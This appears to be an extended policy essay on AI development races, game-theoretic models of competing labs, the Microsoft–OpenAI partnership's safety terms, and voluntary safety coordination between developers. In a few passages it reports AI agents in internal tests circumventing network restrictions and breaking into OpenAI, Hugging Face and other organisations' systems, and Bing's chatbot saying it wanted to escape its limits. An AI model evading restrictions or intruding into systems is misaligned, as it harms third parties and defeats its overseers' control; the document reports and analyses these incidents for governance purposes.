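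The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. The 75% probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three labs would spend half their chips on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. Gan extrapolated the figures for two and four labs from that assumption. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the smallest acceptable cut for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though for less specific scenarios.

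In this model, one lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If it almost stops capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three labs. The number of labs, N, also affects how rivals respond to a small slowdown. They slow down too if Π ÷ B is greater than N × (N − 2), where Π is the prize, and speed up if it is smaller. The condition for slowing down always holds with two labs, but with four the prize would have to be worth more than eight times B.

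### Waiting for a rival to go first

Releasing second can also be an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing a product shows whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits may learn from its rival's experience, but it gives up some of the market to the firm that went first.

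In the model, both firms may release too early, or each may wait for the other to test the market when they would jointly be better off going ahead. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from the first mistake to the second. When the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early and neither mistake occurs.

A simple case with perfect private testing shows why firms might rush. Suppose a safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself, an unsafe one loses it 4.5, and a product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An early release then loses 0.1 on average, so the two firms together would do best to wait. But a firm that releases first keeps 65% of the market, instead of half, if both products turn out safe.

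If the products' flaws are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time, and the larger share is worth 0.096, which isn't quite enough to justify releasing early. If the products share all their flaws, both are safe 80% of the time, the larger share is worth 0.12, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. Even with unrelated flaws, a firm that expects its rival to release early will do the same, because they would split the first period's loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, which neither firm would have started alone.

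When private testing is poor, shared flaws instead give a firm a stronger reason to wait, because it can learn a lot about its own product from a rival's release. Frontier developers test their models before release but still discover serious problems afterwards, so both effects are possible.

### Whether two firms can slow down together

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is the most pessimistic about two competitors. In its model, the first to deploy AGI wins nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Each player expects the other to deploy if it waits, so it faces the danger either way, and the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of its decision. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't discourage the players from racing, but it makes more of the races they enter harmful on balance. Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage or requiring the winner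 to share the prize.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can observe each other throughout and change speed at any time in response. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

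What happens depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise in a single number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or stay at the safety threshold.
- Above (1 − g) × α, staying at the threshold can be stable but unrestrained racing can't.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it by slowing down if the other keeps racing. When they cooperate, the firm behind runs at full speed and the leader may pause until it catches up. The leader won't pause if safety is already too far behind, because the wait would be too long.

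A greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because only in the former can a player's restraint change what its rival does. Waiting is pointless if the rival will deploy regardless, but can be worthwhile if the rival is watching and might also wait. Frontier developers can observe each other's releases and respond within months, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that model has only two firms, and keeping a bargain is probably harder with five.

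Hidden work makes the safe pace even harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks the bargain can then build up a lead before the other responds. In the middle range, when racing isn't so dangerous that firms would hold back anyway, the safe pace survives only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms therefore have to watch each other more closely when they think racing is less dangerous.

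Armstrong and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Both conclusions can be right, because teams in their model choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to take more risks, and the team has no later chance to reward the rival's restraint or punish its speed. Information helps firms cooperate when they can respond to it later. Even in the one-choice model, public information can be safer than private information if teams don't much mind losing and skill matters little.

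For developers that release models several times a year, the repeated game is the better guide. But it may be a poor guide to the last stage of a race, because a company that believes its next model will settle the outcome has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do later.

### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each participant to run a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 participants.

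In every round, each participant chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and paid more for that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

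Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

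The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It disappeared, and if anything reversed, among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

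Every participant had one opponent, so the experiment can't show how adding a third or fourth competitor would change behavior. Unsafe choices also endangered only the person who made them, whereas most of the models are about shared disasters. The experiment's most useful evidence is about imitation. If companies behave like the participants, one careless developer could affect the others more than the number of developers does.

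### What changes when partners split

A break-up adds at most one developer, and in the models where more developers mean more danger, a fifth matters less than a third. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, the third team adds 11 to 33 percentage points to the risk of disaster and the fifth adds 6 to 10. In Gan's main case, four labs already use every chip they can for capability research, so a fifth changes nothing. Polborn's model implies a slight improvement from adding a fifth. Microsoft's arrival alone probably had a small effect, because there were already at least four strong competitors. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI may have mattered more, because there were fewer competitors then.

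But ending a partnership also changes things that these models hold fixed, such as who gets the chips. If a cloud company takes chips back from its partner to train its own models, two developers divide the supply that one used. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect more of that supply to go toward speed. If there are still few enough firms, each also becomes less safe because it has fewer chips.

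When Microsoft couldn't supply enough computing capacity, OpenAI bought some from Amazon and others, which encouraged those suppliers to build more. That is closer to Gan's assumption that every lab has its own chips. Gan's assumption is better over several years, but a fixed supply is the better assumption over a year or so, because the few companies that make advanced chips can't expand much in that time. Total risk rises under both assumptions when a new developer enters, but the newcomer leaves fewer chips for everyone else only if the supply is fixed.

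Former partners also start out knowing an unusual amount about each other. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting a team could reduce danger only in very specific situations, and only if its parts somehow forgot each other's capabilities. Microsoft and OpenAI can't forget what they know, and Microsoft has reportedly used technical information about OpenAI's models to judge its own. In the one-choice model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous when the two are close in capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps them slow down together because neither can hide a lead for long.

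The effect reverses if Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods ends, as it may by 2030. Gan finds that if every lab immediately published every discovery about capabilities, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. A licence between two partners is a much weaker version of this, especially if only one of them has to share. Still, when such a licence ends, the partner that had been sharing has more to gain from a head start.

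How far behind a developer is also affects the pressure to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader responds only to the team in second place, so an entrant that is far behind has no effect on the leader's safety. Fudenberg and Koh expect that entrant to go as fast as it can, and the experiment offers weak evidence that people who are behind take more risks. In Gan's contest, a lab six months behind two equal leaders still has about a 24% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. Microsoft is probably less than a year behind, so it has good reason to keep racing and is close enough to worry OpenAI.

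The partners' technology may also have the same weaknesses, because a developer that builds on what it learned from its partner is more likely to repeat its partner's mistakes. Choi and colleagues find that shared flaws make a premature release more likely when testing is good. Microsoft says it built its recent models without training them on another model's output. That should make their flaws less similar to its partner's, although researchers across the industry use many of the same methods.

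In Polborn's model, it also matters who the newcomer is. One developer that cares more about winning than the rest could make all of them less careful, whether there are three or ten. A company with a large software business may have less need to win, and more to lose from an accident, than a start-up whose whole value depends on AI. On that reasoning, Microsoft is a less worrying entrant than many others would be.

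Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI also means it gains if OpenAI wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the stake lowers Microsoft's enmity; in Tan's, it means the prize is shared. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% when each gets nothing from the other's success and about 32% when each would get 27% of it. The real effect is smaller because OpenAI has no comparable stake in Microsoft. But if Microsoft sold its shares, it would have more reason to race against OpenAI, even though the number of developers would be the same.

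## What happens to the safety terms in a partnership contract

A partnership can affect safety directly, as well as by changing the number of developers. A partner can review a model before its release, examine systems that no outsider has seen, promise not to build certain things, or refuse to supply computers for a project it considers dangerous. Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership allowed for some version of each, so it is the best example of how much protection these measures offer and what happens to them when the partners loosen their ties.

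### The joint Deployment Safety Board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process for reviewing new models, run by a Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or use in a product. Staff wrote up how they had looked for and reduced risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The partners put GPT-4 and several other models through this process. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product.

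In principle, this review was a useful check. Microsoft's reviewers understood the technology, saw models before the public did and worked for a company whose reputation would suffer from a bad release. But both partners stood to make money from each release. Microsoft's paper also left out the thresholds, and in August 2024 two members of Congress were still asking Sam Altman what the threshold was, how the board made decisions and who could overrule a safety veto (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

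By then the public knew that Microsoft had bypassed the board at least once. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose (2024), a New York Times journalist, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that the board learned of it from reports of Bing acting strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

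A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, he said Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, with some results from an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed it beforehand but approved it later.

Shaw's correction confirms that Microsoft skipped the review, but not that the board stood by afterwards, which Kokotajlo knew only second-hand. Still, approving a test after the fact does little to discourage the next one. Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely slowed anything down. That is one critic's impression, and a review can improve a model without delaying it.

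OpenAI's directors did not get reliable information about the joint committee either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also didn't tell them about the test in India.

In May 2026, Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Harrison Dupré describes the board as internal, so it may not have been the joint board.

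It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. When OpenAI (2025) described its oversight of major releases in February 2025, it named its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its directors. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention the joint board when they announced their new terms that October. Even if the board still exists, it probably covers less than it used to, because it has no obvious authority over what Amazon does with OpenAI's models or over the models that Microsoft now trains alone. Without the board, OpenAI's releases would no longer need a second company's approval, but judging by the known record, that approval was easy to avoid.

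### Access to secrets and control of computing

A partner that can inspect an unreleased model may notice a danger that the developer has missed or played down. Microsoft's licence allows it some inspection, but the licence is a commercial right. The partners have announced no duty for Microsoft to look for dangers or report any it finds.

In 2023, only "a select few teams" at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times. Such limits help safety because every extra team with access to the weights is another target for thieves.

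Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's research methods if experts verified AGI before 2030. That timing is odd for a safety measure, because a second opinion would be most valuable then.

Control over computing looks like a much stronger safeguard, because a supplier could refuse to run a training project that it thought unsafe. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Microsoft is not known to have refused a project for this reason, and if it had, it would have lost cloud revenue and delayed its own products.

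In November 2023, Microsoft used its leverage to help bring back the chief executive whom OpenAI's directors had just fired. The directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission before profit, so whether or not their decision was right, Microsoft's leverage worked against the people who were supposed to provide independent oversight.

OpenAI now rents computing from several companies, so no single supplier can easily stop a dangerous project.

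### Did the AGI terms restrain risk or divide profits?

The AGI clause, the bar on Microsoft's AGI work and the cap on its training computation all sound like safety measures, and OpenAI's own explanation in 2019 gives some support for reading them that way. OpenAI said, as quoted by Willison, that building a product to pay for computing "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its pre-AGI technology instead. It also promised that licences for AGI itself would benefit its nonprofit and humanity rather than its investors.

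On this reading, the clause let directors with no duty to make a profit decide what to do with the most powerful systems. The bar and the cap kept Microsoft from using what it learned to build AGI outside those directors' control. A cap on computation is also a plausible safety rule, since California's law uses computation to identify frontier models.

The clause can also be read as settling who would make money from AGI. The reported 2023 definition of AGI was based on profits, so whether Microsoft's licence covered a system would have depended on how much money it made, regardless of how dangerous it was. The clause also didn't stop OpenAI from building or releasing AGI.

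The reasons given for lifting the bar fit this second reading. In October 2025 the partners said that the new provisions would let each company "independently continue advancing innovation and growth". Mustafa Suleyman had also complained that the training cap limited what Microsoft could build. Neither explanation addresses whether Microsoft's entry would be dangerous, which the partners would probably have discussed if they had seen the bar mainly as a protection for the public.

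The October computing thresholds apply only until AGI is declared, which also suggests that they are meant to protect OpenAI's head start rather than to reduce risk. OpenAI would no longer need that protection after the declaration, but a limit meant to reduce risk should be at its strictest then. The partners may have had different reasons for the original cap, though.

Terms written for commercial reasons can still make the world safer. The bar kept a very rich company out of the race for several years, which is a benefit in many models of racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capabilities are known, a larger lead also lets the leader take more care.

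A private restriction protects the lead of the company that holds it. This one didn't require OpenAI to be careful, and it left Google and Anthropic free to compete, so OpenAI still had reasons to hurry. No outsider could enforce it, and OpenAI could trade it away, as it did when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. A public rule would have applied to OpenAI too, and OpenAI could not have traded it away.

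The profit reading therefore explains more of the known terms, but it doesn't fully explain the AGI clause. Until October 2025, OpenAI could reportedly declare AGI on its own and withhold later technology from Microsoft, its main investor. If OpenAI's directors had been strong enough to use that power, the clause could have prevented a hasty release through Microsoft's products.

### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

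The October 2025 agreement replaced that exclusion with a condition. Microsoft's rights now included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The partners did not explain the phrase. It could refer to protections that OpenAI builds into a model before Microsoft receives it, in which case Microsoft would eventually get every model. Or it could mean that OpenAI may withhold a model until Microsoft meets certain standards, which would preserve part of the old exclusion.

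It is also unclear who decides whether guardrails are appropriate. The independent panel was to verify AGI, and the partners did not say it would also judge safety. If the full contract is equally vague, the condition could create another opportunity for hold-up. OpenAI could delay handing over a valuable model by calling it unsafe, much as the printer in Klein and colleagues' example could claim the press had broken down. Microsoft would struggle to tell a genuine warning from a bargaining tactic.

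The licence terms that Willison quotes from the partners' April 2026 announcement don't include the guardrail condition. It may well remain in the contract, but the public can't check.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

A close partnership can also rush a release. Microsoft announced a version of Bing with a chatbot in February 2023, and Altman came to Microsoft to discuss it. Within two weeks, a two-hour conversation with the chatbot had left Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023). The chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the limits of a search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023).

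Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that similar problems had already appeared during public testing in India the previous November. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

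When reporters asked about the early signs, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. It did not mention the trial with early GPT-4, which it acknowledged only in 2024.

Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended testing in public, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," in an interview quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Microsoft's paper for the British summit described extensive testing with OpenAI before the launch, further rounds of its own and a gradual release. The paper listed limits on conversation length among the company's precautions, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports that Microsoft imposed a limit of five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day after users ran into trouble in the first week.

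Neither company could have launched this product so quickly alone, because OpenAI had no search engine and Microsoft had no comparable model. Together they released technology based on GPT-4 to the public before OpenAI released GPT-4 itself in March. Shaw said that a predecessor of the joint safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of that technology. If so, the partners' review allowed the launch despite OpenAI's warning.

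The episode did little lasting harm, and Microsoft responded within days. It isn't evidence that developers are more careful without partners, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT under its own name a few months earlier. A break-up may even remove a useful source of warnings, because OpenAI knew enough about Bing to point out its faults but may know much less about a product that Microsoft builds on its own models.

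### Whether protective structures survive investors

OpenAI also relied on its unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and a cap limited investors' profits. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, testified that the company had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra. But she said the directors needed management to keep them informed and had come to doubt what Altman told them.

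Legal scholars have asked whether any such structure can hold. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call it "amoral drift" when companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a buyer offers shareholders a high price for a company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Each shareholder has too few votes to affect the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution may sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to pollute before a buyer makes an offer.

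OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving shareholders less power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Like shareholders, employees and suppliers with large financial stakes, whom the paper calls "superstakeholders", want the company's value to grow, but they can also halt its work by withholding their skills or computing power. OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, ending in February 2024. Employees therefore had a lot to lose in November 2023, when they threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs.

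Weiss is similarly sceptical in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Directors without a financial interest may hold formal control and still defer to a company that controls the money or computing, because the start-up would otherwise fail. They may also know less about the technology than the managers they oversee.

Weiss doubts that profit caps help much with investors like Microsoft, which want customers for their other products and early access to technology. A cap can even backfire, because an owner who gains little from long-term success may be less willing to accept lower profits now for the sake of safety.

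Both works discuss remedies, but none is easy to apply. The Harvard chapter suggests paying employees partly according to safety results, but concedes that safety is hard to measure and that some harms would appear long after a typical three-year share award had paid out. Weiss warns that unusual company structures may drive away money and talent, and notes that directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to put safety first.

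Most of this argument rests on OpenAI, particularly on one weekend in 2023. Employees may have backed Altman partly because they trusted him or thought the board had acted badly, not only to protect their shares. Anthropic's trust, which chooses most of its directors, may prove stronger. But the Harvard chapter points out a weakness in how the trustees can be held to their purpose. Anthropic and its larger long-term shareholders can sue them, yet shareholders have little reason to sue trustees for allowing something risky and profitable.

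### Who is missing from the negotiation

Even honest companies in a well-structured partnership have a reason to bargain away safety terms. Suppose a joint review costs two partners 10 in delayed sales, saves them 4 by catching embarrassing faults, and prevents 20 in harm to other people. The review has a net benefit of 14 across everyone affected, but the partners gain 6 by dropping it, and they can split that gain however they like.

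Grossman and Hart's managers would drop the review too, because they always reach the decision that is efficient for the people taking part, without counting harm to others. The partners would keep the review if they had to pay for more than 6 of that harm. They also have good reason to keep terms that mainly protect themselves, such as rules against theft of the weights. The terms at greatest risk are those that slow a profitable product to protect people outside the partnership.

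OpenAI needed both regulators and Microsoft to agree to its October 2025 restructuring. According to Fortune (2025), the restructuring went ahead once OpenAI had regulatory approval and had addressed Microsoft's concerns. In a letter that Weiss discusses, a group including three Nobel laureates had urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware that April to block the plan, but the group's agreement was not required.

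OpenAI's nonprofit had a place in the negotiations and a duty to the public. David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 and 2025 deals with Microsoft without properly assessing what it received. He relied on the facts as Musk's lawyers presented them. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Both sides were arguing about money, and a fair price for the nonprofit would not replace a safety term that protected people outside the company.

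Those people usually can't go to court over it. The Harvard chapter explains that typically only directors and the state attorney general can sue to make a nonprofit's directors follow its mission. Public officials therefore have to act for everyone else, and in 2026 they did so more directly.

In June, Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6 (Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, seeking a court order that would require the company to test and develop its models safely (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, 2026). OpenAI and its partners can't waive requirements like these in their next contract, although a government can drop them for its own reasons.

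## Safety coordination between companies that compete

Governments now check some frontier models, but most safety cooperation between developers is still voluntary. When partners give up a joint review or a right to inspect, competitors have to agree on whatever replaces it.

The usefulness of a safety arrangement between competitors depends on whether it binds a company that has just entered the market, whether others can check that members comply, and whether complying could make a developer lose its lead. Promises that are harder to keep could do more good than easy ones, which may change nothing, but companies also have more reason to break them.

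### Sharing warnings

Competing developers share warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum's announcements up to February 2026 list no later member. Microsoft and OpenAI both belong, so this channel did not depend on the exclusive terms of their partnership. But xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are not members, nor are Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers.

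In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on what to share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and information about threats, such as evidence of who is trying to steal or manipulate a model. It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Forum's staff spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part.

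Little is public about what members have shared. The 2025 announcement gives two early examples: the Forum helped pass on lessons from jailbreaks that Anthropic published and from OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. Both involved material that the companies were publishing anyway. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had since shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to develop guidance on prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses, but the update describes no specific case. Secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how often a warning from one company has led another to change a model.

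In a better-documented case, the warning was public. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper also reports that after OpenAI disclosed the problem, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth.

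Anthropic learned something important from a competitor's failure, but it could not have learned it much sooner through a sharing agreement, because OpenAI didn't yet know what it had seen. OpenAI could have reported the odd traffic in May without explaining it, but companies probably hesitate to do that because an unexplained fault is embarrassing and may turn out to be nothing.

A company loses very little by sharing a jailbreak, but it may lose more by sharing news of a dangerous new capability, because that can reveal how far ahead it is. Developers therefore have most reason to share when they face a common opponent. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), would protect the sharing of information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats. It would also cover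 attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, which American developers already share a commercial interest in preventing.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. This would help with new developers only if they want to take part. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) also calls for clearer legal protections, which suggests that some companies still hold information back.

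### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards for the other, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It looked for flattery of users, willingness to help with harmful requests, attempts at self-preservation and signs that a model might undermine human oversight. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users too much.

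OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were somewhat easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often and got more answers wrong.

Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which is a good sign that the tests were honest. But every model tested had already been released, so no finding could have delayed its launch. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Each company used tests it had developed while working on its own models, which makes the scores hard to compare.

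On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, breaching terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later said the dispute was unrelated to the joint exercise.

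Even so, the dispute shows why such tests are hard to extend. A company that studies a rival's model closely enough to find its weaknesses also learns about its strengths. The most useful safety tests would examine the models developers least want competitors to see, which are unreleased models with the safeguards off.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated the exercise. Their more recent proposals rely on outside testers, who can look at an unreleased model without gaining a commercial advantage.

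### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI would have to give up its whole lead to keep its charter's promise to stop competing, but OpenAI decides when the promise applies. By August 2026, Anthropic, plausibly the kind of project the charter describes, led Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI went on competing. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI, or that OpenAI was closer. But the charter names no outside judge, so a company that didn't want to keep the promise could always make such an argument.

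OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft may also have made the pledge harder to honour. Until April 2026 Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's consent to give them to another developer. The end of exclusivity made the pledge easier to honour in this respect, but it also gave OpenAI more customers it could lose by doing so.

Some AI companies' safety frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor moves first. A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

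OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

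Anthropic's 2024 policy had a comparable exception. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing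 ahead".

Two serious arguments support these clauses. A developer that keeps strict safeguards while others drop theirs may lose its customers without making anyone safer. And a company that couldn't adjust its rules later might write weaker ones to begin with.

Clauses like this become a problem when several companies have them. Suppose four developers keep their safeguards at 10 on some scale, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 4. Each of the four may calculate that lowering its own safeguards to 5, just above the newcomer's, would add little risk. If all four do so, the total risk rises a great deal, even though each preferred to stay at 10. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI accounts for how the others will respond.

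One careless entrant could therefore lower standards at companies that have never dealt with it, much as the loosest player does in Polborn's model.

California's SB 53 makes safety frameworks somewhat more binding. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework and comply with it. They can still change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law would not stop a developer from using a clause about rivals, but it makes it harder to do so quietly.

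### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems.
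2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But Stan (2026) points out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the accord has no penalties and no timeline. It also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. President Trump called it "morally binding".

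Keeping to the accord should require little change from the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. Compliance is also hard for outsiders to check. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals would have to take the company's word that it was complying.

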